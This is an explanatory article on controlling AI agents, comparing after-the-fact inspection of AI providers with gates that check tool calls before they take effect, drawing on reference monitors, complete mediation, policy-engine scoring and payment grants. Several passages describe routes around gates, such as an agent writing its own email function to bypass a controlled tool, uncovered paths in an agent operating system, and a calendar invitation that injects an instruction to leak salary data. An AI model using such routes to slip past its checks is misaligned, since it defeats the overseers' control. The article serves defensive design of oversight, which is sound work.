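# Inspecting AI Providers After the Fact and Gating AI Agent Actions in Advance

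## What are provider inspection and action gating?

Provider inspection and action gating are two ways of controlling what AI agents do. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, usually through software tools. It may pay an invoice, delete a file or email a customer without a person deciding on that step. In provider inspection, a regulator or outside auditor uses records, tests and interviews to examine the company that supplies the agent or the model inside it. An action gate checks an action after the agent has chosen it but before it takes effect, and can stop a payment, for example, before any money moves. "Ex post inspection versus ex ante gating" (after the event versus before it) is a convenient label for the choice, but it combines several questions that have separate answers.

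### How an agent acts

Companies already use agents to write software and run parts of their business. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic put its Claude model in charge of a small office vending machine. Claude was told to make a profit, and it chose the stock and set the prices. It found suppliers for specialty drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and finished the month at a loss. An improved version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

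A language model only produces text, so it cannot move money or open a database by itself. The programmer who builds an agent therefore gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, breaks the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a request along with the list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The application runs the corresponding code, then sends the output back to the model, which either answers or makes another call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same division of labour: "The model never runs anything on its own." With a refund tool, for instance, the model might supply an order number, and ordinary software would issue the refund.

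An agent's action takes effect when software executes the tool call, so the last chance to stop it comes between the call and its execution. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for supervising agents in business use, notes that all current agent software exposes this point, because it coincides with the tool-call interface. Few products expose the earlier stage at which the agent forms its plan. A check at the tool call can block an unauthorised action, but it does not improve the agent's judgment or accuracy.

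Either the customer or the model provider may execute a tool call. According to Anthropic, most of its models' tool calls go to tools that run in the customer's own application. For web search, page fetching and some code execution, Anthropic runs the tool on its own servers, sometimes several times in a row, and the customer's application usually receives the calls only after they are complete. The model provider can therefore be part of the execution path, the route from a proposed action to its effect. A gate around the customer's own software would receive those calls too late to block them.

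"Execution path" can also mean the sequence of steps that the agent has taken so far. The model picks each step as it goes, so two runs of the same task may differ. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports paths that range from a handful of steps to thousands. A sequence can be harmful even when each step is harmless on its own. For example, an agent does nothing wrong by reading a customer database or by sending an email to an outside address, but if it reads the database and then sends the email, it may have leaked the data.

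### Who stands where

Several organisations usually share responsibility for one agent. The European Union's AI Act, the regulation that Gardhouse and colleagues analyse, distinguishes the model provider, which develops a general-purpose model, from the system provider, which builds an application on top of it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. One company can fill more than one of these roles, as Anthropic did with its vending machine. Users give the agent its tasks, and its actions affect people who may have had no say in any of this.

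"Deployer" can refer to different companies in different texts. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the firm between the model's maker and the user, which adapts the model to a particular purpose. It uses "user" for the party that the Act calls the deployer, and "developer" for the model's maker, which the Act calls the provider. Here, "deployer" has the Act's meaning.

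The parties also know different things. According to Reed and colleagues, the developer knows the model's limits and known failures but not what customers will do with it, while the organisation that deploys it knows the task but may not know about those failures. The regulator is a public authority, such as a financial supervisor or a data protection agency, that sets or enforces the rules for an activity. It is further removed than either of them and depends largely on what the companies in the chain record and disclose.

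### The two mechanisms

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) narrowly defines a "runtime guardrail", and the definition works well for an action gate. A runtime guardrail operates during execution and can allow, deny, delay or reshape an action, or escalate it to a person for a decision. The definition excludes policy documents, management procedures and later audits. A gate can fail by letting a harmful action through or by stopping a harmless one (a false block).

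Prompt instructions and human approval are both easy to confuse with a gate. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an instruction in the agent's prompt, such as an order never to email customer data without approval, makes a violation less likely but can't prevent it if the model goes ahead. Human reviewers can approve or refuse only the actions that reach them, so some mechanism has to decide which actions to hold and what the reviewer sees. On this view, approval is one of the things a gate can require. That seems right, and it explains why "put a human in the loop" is an incomplete design.

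Provider inspection covers more than action gating does. Reed and colleagues write that supervisors need to judge whether a firm considered the risks before it put a system into operation, and to understand failures well enough to evaluate its plan for preventing a repeat. Supervisors can't do this from a single tool call, because it involves questions about testing, staffing and management. The remedies are also broader. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority temporarily prohibited the use of OpenAI's ChatGPT over its handling of personal data. That order applied to the whole service, whereas a gate would have dealt with one output at a time.

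Both mechanisms depend on an audit trail, the stored record of what an agent proposed, what a person or program decided about it, and what happened. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Auditable Agents* that only a control operating during execution can both watch actions and create protected records of them as they occur. A gate can therefore produce much of the evidence that an inspector later reads.

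### Timing, object and operator

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) uses "ex ante" and "ex post" in their ordinary policy sense, to distinguish measures by timing: ex ante measures prevent harm, and ex post measures respond to it. Licensing and pre-release testing are mainly preventive, while incident reports and duties to take down content are mainly responsive. Liability does some of each, because it compensates victims afterwards and the threat of it makes companies careful beforehand. Prevention is more valuable when harm is fast or irreversible, but someone has to predict the harm, and prevention risks restricting a good deal of harmless activity.

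An authority or a firm makes a separate choice about whether to examine a whole company, including everything it makes and does, or a single action. Anthropic's vending machine shows why this choice matters. Giving away a games console was a single action, and a rule against free electronics would have caught it. The discounts were each small, but the damage they did together showed in the month's accounts.

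| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **The company and its product** | Approval of a model before release. Example: a government tests a new model before the public can use it. | Provider inspection. Example: an authority examines the supplier of an agent that is already on the market. |
| **The single action** | Action gate. Example: software holds a payment until a manager approves it. | Review of action logs. Example: an auditor reconstructs why an agent emailed confidential data to an outsider. |

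In the upper row of the table, "before" means before the public gets the model, and in the lower row it means before one step takes effect. Inspection and gating sit in opposite corners, so they differ in both timing and object. The objection that inspection comes too late is about timing, so it applies equally to reading logs but not to pre-release approval. The objection that a company-wide examination is too coarse to catch a bad payment is about the object, so it applies to pre-release approval too.

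The United States has an arrangement close to pre-release approval under Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, describes a voluntary framework in which the government may have access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before release. In October, the administration had still not published the framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order stops short of formal licensing or mandatory clearance, but Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system. Under either description, the review covers the model and does not clear any action an agent later takes with it.

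The firm itself, a third party it hires or the state can operate either mechanism. Under the AI Act, a "notified body", which is a designated outside organisation, certifies some suppliers' assessments, while public authorities can evaluate systems already in use. At the level of actions, Reed and colleagues consider monitoring by the regulated firm "or even directly by the regulator", together with guardrails that prevent unwanted actions. A law could combine gating with inspection by requiring companies to run the gates and sending officials to check them, so officials would not have to approve every payment themselves.

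### When a rule applies and when somebody checks it

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) draws a further distinction between rule timing, the stage of an algorithm's life that a rule governs, and scrutiny timing, the stage at which someone assesses compliance. The stages are ex-ante (before training), ex-interim (after training and before deployment) and ex-post (after deployment).

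A lender might train a model to decide who gets credit. A ban on using a protected characteristic as an input is an ex-ante rule, since it constrains the model before any training. A regulator could check compliance when it licenses the lender, or in an assessment before the model goes live. It could also wait until the lender's decisions show a racial disparity and then look at the inputs. Waiting saves money because the regulator investigates only where something has gone wrong, but by then the harm has already happened. Some rules, such as those about actual lending outcomes, can be checked only after lending starts.

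Gillis and colleagues favour rules for the ex-interim stage in many settings. Loan defaults depend partly on who applies and on the state of the economy, so a regulator that looks only at outcomes may punish a lender for bad luck. It can instead test the trained model, which is a fixed function from an applicant's details to a decision. This argument applies less well to agents. Kaptein and colleagues argue that an agent has no single behaviour to verify in advance, because it may take a different path each time. Tests before release can still reveal common failures, but they cannot cover every sequence of actions that will occur in use.

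*Regulating Algorithms* uses "ex-ante" to mean before training, not before an action. An action gate belongs to that paper's ex-post stage because it operates after deployment, even though it acts before each payment or email. The idea still applies to single actions. For example, a company can write a spending limit in January, have a gate apply it to an order in March, and have an auditor test the same order against the same limit in June.

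*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account of oversight, treats the January step as the most important. It argues that intervening in each action erodes the autonomy that makes agents useful, and that watching aggregate patterns is too coarse to prevent some harms. It therefore proposes that the person in charge set out rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts. Something must still apply the rules when the agent acts, and a gate is an obvious candidate for enforcing a hard limit.

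### One purchase order

Koch describes a procurement agent, which buys goods for a company. It can search approved vendors' catalogues, retrieve contract data, compare quotes, draft purchase orders and send requests for approval. The company's rules confine it to approved vendors and require human approval above €5,000, Koch's illustrative threshold. Suppose the agent is about to issue an order for €6,200 of computer monitors, and the company bought the agent from a software firm that built it on another company's model.

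Any pre-release approval of the model happened months ago. The examiners may have learned a lot about the model's general abilities, but they had no access to this company's vendor list or budget. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once its model runs with particular tools in a particular setting.

The gate receives the tool call with the vendor's identity and the amount. It confirms that the vendor is on the list, finds that €6,200 exceeds the threshold, and holds the order until a manager decides. If the manager refuses, the vendor never receives the order. If the agent had picked the wrong monitors at €4,000 from the same vendor, both rules would have allowed the order.

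A reviewer who sees the order in the logs weeks later can ask whether anyone approved it. Nian and colleagues show that if the log has no field for approvals, the reviewer cannot determine whether the order complied, however many other events the log contains. If the field exists but is empty, the company can discipline someone, repair the process and perhaps return the monitors.

In a provider inspection, inspectors would ask the software firm how it tested the agent, which failures it knew about and what it told its customers. They would probably never come across this order unless a complaint led them to it. If they found that the agent often misreads quantities in quotes, correcting that fault could improve later orders at every company that uses the product, but the vendor would already have the €6,200.

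## Can a body outside the execution path control a single action?

In the purchase-order example, the gate was the only mechanism that could keep the €6,200 from the vendor. A short argument extends that result to any single action:

1. Preventing an action means that the action never takes effect.
2. To prevent one action while letting others through, something must receive the proposed action before it takes effect and must be able to withhold the effect.
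3. A body that receives only records of completed actions gets each action too late to withhold it.
4. Preventive control over single actions therefore requires a component in the execution path.

The words "while letting others through" limit the argument to controls that choose between actions. A company can also prevent an action by never giving the agent the means to perform it. An agent without an email tool cannot send email, so nothing has to examine its messages. Kaptein and colleagues count this as enforcement, but it blocks harmless messages along with harmful ones.

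A body can be outside the company that runs the agent and still be in the execution path. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists six places for a check, from a guard beside the model to the service that receives the request. That service may belong to a bank that has never dealt with the agent's provider, but it is in the path because the request has to reach it. A check there is harder to bypass than one near the model and has firmer power to refuse, but it has less information about the task, often only whose credential the agent used.

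Step 2 requires two abilities, and a component can have one without the other. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* calls them mediation (observing an action and evaluating it against the rules) and enforcement (blocking or changing it). For example, Kaptein and colleagues recommend that companies first run a new rule in "flag-only" mode, in which software in the execution path evaluates every proposed action and logs the result but lets every action proceed. Ordinary monitoring tools have neither ability. According to *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026), tools that collect logs and traces from agents are inherently retrospective, because they gather data for later inspection and do not directly influence the agent while it runs.

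### Reference monitors and complete mediation

Computer scientists worked out what a preventive component needs long before AI agents existed. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel's report, pointed out that a barrier around the machine does nothing against a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write programs. The defence had to be in the process that controls how programs execute.

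The panel favoured a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough to test completely. Anderson applied these requirements to the HIS 635, a computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the machine suspended that check during most of the operating system's work on the user's behalf. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

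Requiring the check to run every time is close to what security engineers call complete mediation, in which every access to a protected resource must pass the check that governs it. Surapani and colleagues apply the principle to agents by checking each tool call when it happens, instead of relying on a broad permission granted at the start. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) adds that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. A gate on a mailbox tool achieves little if the agent can also reach the mailbox directly and delete messages while the tool is running.

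Developers can easily miss a route around a gate. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system that checks agents' requests, and the first version of the paper claimed that the checks covered all 123 paths from agent to system. The author withdrew the claim after building a test that enumerated the paths and found 59, of which 43 went through a check. The checks did cover all the agents' tool calls, so the gaps were elsewhere in the system. A company that relies on a gate should want this kind of count, because a diagram that places the gate in the path does not show the routes around it.

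*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that a rule in the prompt cannot serve as a reference monitor, because it reaches the model through the same input as the untrusted text it is supposed to control, and that text can override it. A check outside the model avoids this weakness, but it must still cover every path to an action.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things such as open a file, and sends network traffic through a similar check. If a tool run by a coding agent contains one harmful operation among many harmless ones, AgentBouncer can block that operation and let the others proceed. It blocks the call before the operating system executes it, so the harmful operation never takes effect.

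### Prospective and retrospective modes

Kaptein and colleagues describe two modes for a policy engine, software that evaluates an agent's actions against a company's rules. In prospective mode, the engine intercepts each proposed action before execution and can prevent a violation. In retrospective mode, it receives the logs after each step is complete, so it can raise an alert or support an audit but cannot prevent the violation it has found. Retrospective mode therefore cannot satisfy a legal duty to prevent violations. Sometimes it is a company's only option, because an outside agent service may give its customers logs but no way to intervene.

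Compliance can also be voluntary, where the agent calls the engine itself and can skip the call, or enforced, where no action can execute without passing through the engine. Kaptein and colleagues argue that only enforced compliance gives a guarantee that anyone can verify.

Even that guarantee holds only if the agent acts through tools the engine controls. An agent that can run code might bypass the controlled email tool by writing its own function for sending email. The paper therefore calls interception "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant". For high-risk uses, it recommends limiting the agent's ability to run code or confining that code to a controlled environment.

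Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a Dutch company that is developing such an engine. Their paper uses Kyvvu's engine as its example and reports no experiments, which is reason for caution about its claim that checking every step adds only modest overhead. The distinction between the two modes doesn't depend on trusting the paper, because it follows from the order of events, and the admission about interception does little to help Kyvvu sell its product. The paper says that agents call Kyvvu's engine before each step, but by its own standard this counts as enforcement only if the surrounding software makes the call unavoidable.

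### Penalties

A regulator can influence an action that never passes through it. A company that expects a fine for unauthorised payments may test its agent more carefully, narrow the agent's permissions or buy a gate before any payment goes wrong. Defenders of after-the-fact enforcement rightly point to this deterrent effect, and one fine may change the conduct of many companies.

But that influence works through the company's decisions. When the agent issues a payment of €6,200, a fine cannot stop the tool call from reaching the bank. Like a prompt given to a model, a penalty on a company makes a violation less likely but cannot stop one already under way. If the threat of a fine persuades the company to install a gate, the gate, not the fine, prevents the violation, as step 4 requires.

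Agents also make the assumptions behind deterrence less reliable. Reed and colleagues observe that regulation expects people to foresee and control risks, and that legal responsibility for a human agent or a machine usually depends on whether the risk was foreseeable and what precautions were taken. Risks are harder to foresee when an agent chooses its own steps and its deployer may not know the model's weaknesses. A company cannot take a specific precaution against an action it could not predict, but it can still restrict what the agent is able to do. Reed and colleagues conclude that policies for reviewing an agent's decisions are insufficient without such technical restrictions.

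After-the-fact enforcement does something no gate can. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) states, "Oversight can stop an action; governance makes an organization answer for it." A gate can refuse a payment, but it cannot compensate anyone for last month's payments or require a manager to explain them.

### Suspension and revoked credentials

An authority that can shut an agent down, or cancel the credentials it uses to log in to other systems, has more direct control. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, propose giving regulators real-time access to logs and possibly the authority to suspend a system. The regulator would not need to see the agent's next action in advance, because a suspension that works stops every later action, including ones nobody anticipated.

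Those actions fail because some component rejects them. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a design for cloud infrastructure in which agents hold no standing permission to change anything, and every route for making a change accepts only credentials from a central broker. If an authority outside the execution path could order the broker to stop serving an agent, the refusal would still happen in the path, when the agent's next request arrived. A service that checked credentials only at the start of a session would keep accepting requests after the order, which complete mediation rules out.

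This reply refutes the view that the outside authority must examine each action itself. But suspension still depends on a check in the execution path. It is also crude, because it stops harmless actions along with harmful ones, and it cannot prevent an action that took effect before the authority noticed a problem. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective for agents, especially when their actions are consequential and irreversible.

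### Delays, holds and reversals

Many actions take effect only after a delay. A bank may settle a payment the next day, and an email service can hold a message for a few minutes. During the delay, a person far from the agent can examine the action and object to it. Prevention therefore doesn't have to be instant or automatic, and an outside reviewer may do it well.

The delay exists because something holds the effect. *Kairos* (2026) builds a hold into the computer on which the agent runs. Its monitor keeps outgoing effects in a staging area and validates them before releasing them. A monitor that has to decide immediately will refuse some legitimate work or release some attacks, because it often lacks the information to tell them apart. Holding the effect gives it time to gather more information. The monitor must tell the agent about any refusal, so that the agent does not continue as if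 the effect had happened. For a payment, the bank's settlement system holds the effect. In both cases the judgement may come from outside the execution path, but a component in the path has to wait for it.

Holding every action would slow the agent down, so a company has reason to hold only some of them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) recommends real-time intervention for irreversible actions, and suggests confirmation prompts and, where feasible, a way to undo the action. The company can also pause only the steps that depend on a questionable one, so that the agent continues with the rest of its task.

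A reversal differs from a hold because the effect has already occurred. A bank can return money and an administrator can restore a file from a backup, perhaps leaving the victim no worse off, but nobody can make the recipient of a confidential email forget it. Koch argues that a rule belongs in a gate only if the event is observable before execution, the rule is definite enough to apply, the business can tolerate the intervention, and later review would come too late. If a reversal would fully repair the harm, later review is soon enough and the company may not need a gate. The argument in steps 1 to 4 still holds, since the action took effect, but it matters much less in practice.

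### One second, one hour, one day

Whether an outside reviewer can prevent an effect depends on a comparison of times. Let D be the delay between the agent's tool call and its effect, L the time until the log reaches the reviewer, and R the time the reviewer needs to decide and to get a stop order carried out. The reviewer can prevent the effect only if

L + R < D.

Suppose an outside body receives an agent's log once an hour, so L is at most 60 minutes, and takes 30 minutes to respond, which is R. An email takes effect one second after the tool call, so the body's order may arrive as much as an hour and a half too late. A payment takes a day to settle, so the order would arrive at least 22 and a half hours before settlement.

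A series of actions falls between these cases. Suppose the agent starts sending 10,000 emails, one per second, just after a log has gone out. If the stop order takes effect 90 minutes later, the agent has already sent 5,400 emails, and the order prevents the remaining 4,600.

| | One email, effective in a second | 10,000 emails, one per second | One payment, settled in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gate that holds each action for a decision** | In time | In time for all of them | In time |
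| **Outside body with hourly logs and power to order a stop** | Too late | In time for the last 4,600 | In time, if the bank can cancel |
| **Outside body with hourly logs and no such power** | Too late | Can only warn the company | Can only warn the company or the bank |
| **Inspector who arrives three months later** | Too late | Too late | Too late |

Faster logs do not let an outside reviewer stop a single email. With a live feed, L falls to zero, but the 30-minute review still starts after the email has been sent. Software could review the log entry in a tenth of a second, but its stop order might still reach the mail server after the email does. The company can prevent this by holding the email until the review is finished, but that puts the reviewer in the execution path.

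Even with time to spare, the outside body can stop the payment only if it knows whom to contact at the bank and the bank is able and willing to cancel it. Janssen (2026) observes in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that whether a human could have intervened depends on that person's authority and on a usable window at the moment of decision, and that a log of actions alone shows neither. The reviewer also has to measure D to the right effect. If the vendor starts building a custom machine as soon as the order arrives, cancelling the payment 20 hours later protects the buyer's money but leaves the vendor with the cost of the work.

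The inspector who arrives after three months can still prevent later actions of the same kind. Kaptein and colleagues describe one way, which is to use findings from past logs in the checks that determine whether an agent may start its next task. Janssen adds that an audit happens once, while the agents it examines keep producing new behaviour, so a single audit works poorly as the only means of control.

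### Rules written in advance

An outside body can also decide in advance how an action will be handled. A regulator might require human approval for every agent payment above €5,000 and leave each company's software to apply the rule. The regulator would then determine what happens to a particular payment without seeing it, no matter how fast or when the agent acts, at every company the rule covers. When a limit is precise enough for software to apply, this gives an outside body more control over single actions than fines or suspension can. But it depends on the company's software, which is in the execution path. Without that software, the regulator can only punish breaches afterwards.

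*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes anticipatory oversight, which also relies on rules written in advance. The paper's example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Her "normative agenda" sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a matter back to her.

The paper assigns the enforcement of the agenda to three kinds of mechanism:

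- Alignment shapes the agent's own dispositions so that it responds to the agenda.
- Internal containment builds limits into the agent's decision process, such as restrictions on the tools it can use.
- External containment surrounds the agent with sandboxes, network limits and monitors that trigger escalation.

The agenda is "the input to these mechanisms, not a substitute for one". The paper concludes that companies should defer deployment if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and the available mechanisms cannot support it. This is a demanding conclusion for a proposal that appeals because it leaves the agent free to work.

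The mechanisms offer different degrees of assurance. A well-aligned agent may almost always obey a ban on sending unpublished manuscripts to strangers. A filter that blocks attachments to unknown addresses also works when the agent breaks the ban, provided that every message passes through it.

Anticipatory oversight needs inspection as well as enforcement. In the paper's example, the agent declines meetings, each for a sound reason, but over a week most of those meetings are with the group leader's own students. She had not yet formulated a rule that supervision should take priority, so no gate could have applied one. She notices the pattern when she reviews the week's record. She can then add a rule that sends students' meeting requests to her, and a gate can apply it to the next request.

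### Where the component sits and who controls it

Anderson's panel had already separated writing permissions from enforcing them. The monitor had to operate where programs execute, but the permissions came from "an external authority". Military security rules determined who could read which information, and the computer had to apply those rules to each attempt to read it.

The procurement gate works in the same way. Software checks each order against the €5,000 limit, and the check stays at the same point in the execution path whether the finance director, an outside auditor or a statute sets the figure. The company could also move the check from its own software to its bank without changing the limit or who sets it. A demand for "outside control" may therefore concern where the check runs or who has authority over it, and meeting one does not meet the other.

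A regulator can control single payments from outside only if the agent cannot avoid the gate that checks them and the company cannot change the rules alone. The right to set the limit is not enough if some payments bypass the gate. Even a gate that covers every payment does not give the regulator control if the company can raise the limit whenever it likes.

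## How does a gate decide, and which rules can it enforce?

A gate in the execution path can stop an action only if it can detect, before the action takes effect, that the action breaks a rule. Checking a €5,000 limit takes one comparison. Other rules depend on information the gate may have no way of getting, such as what the agent did twenty steps earlier, what a different agent has read, or how the agent would have treated somebody else.

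### One action through a gate

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, who work at a Chinese security company, follow a payment through a gate. A company's treasury authorises an agent to send up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, to a recipient it has already approved. The agent proposes a transfer of 7,500. With the identification and record-keeping that other designs describe, the payment goes through seven steps:

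1. The software that runs the agent's tools intercepts the call and passes it to the gate. The call has to be complete, with the recipient, amount, network and maximum fee filled in, so that the agent cannot choose any of them later.
2. The gate identifies the agent and its principal, the person or organisation on whose authority it acts.
3. The gate evaluates the rules. In this example, a root policy caps transfers at 10,000 and an operational policy caps them at 9,000. The gate also needs evidence that the recipient is on the approved list, that the account holds enough money and that enough people have approved the payment.
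4. The gate decides. It refuses if a rule forbids the transfer, or if any of the evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.
5. If every check succeeds, the gate issues a grant, a single-use permission for this exact transfer.
6. The payment system checks the grant and the current conditions, uses up the grant and makes the transfer.
7. The gate stores a record of the proposed action, the information it used and the decision.

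The operational policy can add restrictions to the root policy but cannot remove or reinterpret any. If a regulator's limit were in the root policy, the company could tighten it but not loosen it by editing its own rules. Somebody with administrative rights could still remove this protection by replacing the root policy.

Step 2 is hard because a credential often identifies only its holder. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a traveller who asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo, with a limit of $1,500. The agent delegates the booking to a second agent, which tries to charge $847 to the traveller's card. The payment service can verify the second agent's credential, but the review found no standard way to send the traveller's instruction and limit along with it. Without them, the service cannot tell this charge from one the traveller never asked for.

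When the gate does have the task's limits, it can refuse some harmful actions without determining why the agent proposed them. In another of the review's examples, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to email salary information to an outside address. The assistant follows the request and tries to look up the salary. The gate refuses the lookup because the user's task covers only reading the calendar, so it does not have to recognise the text in the invitation as an attack.

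Kaptein and colleagues distinguish three outcomes of step 4: pass, steer and block. Steering pauses the agent while the gate adds a hint to the agent's instructions, alerts somebody or requests a person's approval. The company also has to decide what happens when the gate breaks down. Kaptein and colleagues consider blocking everything the only acceptable default where regulation requires a guarantee, so a gate outage would also halt the agents.

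### Stale approvals

An approval is a judgement about one action under the conditions at the time, so it may no longer apply when the action is executed. Suppose a manager approves the 7,500 transfer at noon and the payment system is ready to execute it at three. By then the agent may have changed the recipient, the approval may have expired, the company may have lowered its cap to 5,000, or another payment may have emptied the account.

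The grant deals with this by recording what the decision depended on. It refers to a contract containing the policy versions, an expiry time, and a digital fingerprint of the transfer, the evidence and the surrounding conditions. If the agent substitutes another recipient, the fingerprint no longer matches and the payment system refuses the transfer. If a policy version changes, the grant also becomes invalid and the gate must evaluate the transfer again.

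The last check and the payment have to form one indivisible operation. If the system checked the balance and then paid in a separate step, another payment could empty the account in between. The same requirement prevents two requests from using one grant. To test this, Wu and colleagues had 32 requests compete for a single grant, and exactly one succeeded in each of 100 trials. The test used a small program that kept the grants in memory, so it shows that the design can work as specified but doesn't show that a bank could rely on it.

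Strict matching also refuses harmless payments. In the worked example, the recorded conditions include the account's balance of 10,000. If a customer paid in another 500 before execution, the company would have more money, but the conditions would no longer match and the grant would be useless. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, a 2026 study of how precisely last-moment checks pick out dangerous actions, gives designers a reason to record only the facts that matter to the decision. Here the gate could require a balance of at least 7,500 plus the fee, and ignore deposits.

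Wu and colleagues list limits that apply even to a fresh grant. The grant does not establish that the treasury's instruction expressed what anyone wanted, that the evidence is true, or that the payment system will do what the grant describes. It also does not establish complete mediation, because another route to the account might not require a grant.

### Turning rules into a decision

Kaptein and colleagues express each rule as a function that the gate evaluates before every action:

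π(A, P, s∗, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

The inputs are:

- A, the agent's registered identity, with its purpose, owner, risk class and tools.
- P, the path so far, which lists each completed step with its type, input and output.
- s∗, the action the agent proposes, with its type and input. It has no output yet because it has not run.
- Σ, the shared state, which holds facts about all of the company's agents that no single agent's path contains, such as which of them have read which kinds of data.

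The result is the probability that the action would violate the rule. The function must be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same number and an auditor can reproduce the decision. A language model used as a judge may not be deterministic. Kaptein and colleagues would treat its verdict as one more step in the path, and the fixed rules can then use that verdict as an input.

The gate combines the rules' scores into one:

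v = 1 − ∏(1 − π)

The symbol ∏ means that the gate multiplies the terms for all the rules together. Suppose one rule limits a task to 100 steps, with a score that rises evenly to 1, and the agent has taken 20. That rule gives 0.2. A second rule gives 0.5 because the agent wants to send an outside email after reading moderately sensitive data. The combined score is

v = 1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.5) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

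The company chooses the thresholds. It might allow actions that score below 0.3, send those between 0.3 and 0.8 to a person, and block the rest. Under these thresholds, a person would review this email. Lower thresholds prevent more violations but also stop more useful work.

Kaptein and colleagues describe v as the probability that the action violates at least one rule, which is correct only if the violations are independent. With scores of 0.2 and 0.5, the true probability could range from 0.5, if the first violation occurs only with the second, to 0.7, if the two never occur together. The inputs are also doubtful, because using a fifth of the permitted steps does not give an agent a 20% chance of violating a rule. They acknowledge that Kyvvu's engine uses its scores as indicators of severity, because nobody yet has enough labelled records to calibrate them as probabilities.

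The formula also makes the gate stricter as the company adds rules. Ten rules that each score 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, so they could stop an action that none of them would have stopped alone.

These problems matter less than they might, because most rules that companies need are yes-or-no tests. If any rule returns 1, the product is zero and v is 1, whatever the other rules return. For example, a rule that returns 1 for unapproved vendors blocks any order to them on its own, without calibration.

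### Rules that need the history

Access control, the ordinary method of giving users and programs permissions, can be written as the same function. It returns 0 if the agent may perform this type of action and 1 if it may not. It ignores the path, the shared state and usually the action's contents.

In the earlier example, an agent reads a customer database and then emails an outside address. If the agent has both permissions, access control allows both steps, and it would allow the email whether or not the agent had read the database first. The company cannot fix this by withdrawing a permission, because the agent needs both for legitimate work. A filter that scans the email might find an account number but miss a paraphrase of confidential information.

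A rule that uses P can treat the two emails differently. Kaptein and colleagues give each data source a sensitivity level and score an outside message by dividing the highest level among the sources the agent has accessed by the top of the scale. On a scale of 10, an outside email scores 0.8 if the agent has read a customer database marked 8, and 0.1 if it has read only a price list marked 1. The gate can store the highest level as a single number and update it after every step, so it does not need to search the whole path each time.

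The rule can flag harmless emails because it depends on what the agent has read, not on what the email contains. An agent that consulted the database and then emailed a restaurant about a lunch booking would also get 0.8, so requiring approval is more sensible than blocking.

Software can already enforce rules about sequences of calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a language in which a developer can require one call before or after another, and a monitor that checks each new call against a stored trace of earlier calls and their results. But *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the defences supplied with agents mostly check single calls or prompts. It also warns that rules that make finer distinctions depend on parts of the trace that an attacker may be able to influence. A gate that uses the trace must therefore protect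 it as well as itself.

### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism has no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead. Schneider showed that it can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
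- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right. The monitor cannot let a violation through in the hope of a later correction, because the run might end first.
- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Rules of this kind are called safety properties. They require that some definite bad thing never happens, and the bad thing need not be dangerous.

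A gate can enforce a spending cap. Suppose an agent may pay out no more than €20,000 a month and has already paid €18,500. The gate allows an order for €1,200, which brings the total to €19,700, and refuses the next one for €400, which would bring it to €20,100. In any month that exceeds the cap, some payment is the first to cross it, and the gate can stop that payment. It needs to store only the running total. A gate can also enforce a ban on outside email after a database read, which closely resembles Schneider's example of a ban on sending messages after reading a file.

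A gate cannot enforce the rule "Every request is eventually answered." However long a customer has waited, the agent might still reply later, so the gate can never establish a violation. Halting the agent would only make an answer less likely. Rules that require something good to happen eventually are called liveness properties. Schneider makes the same point about a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

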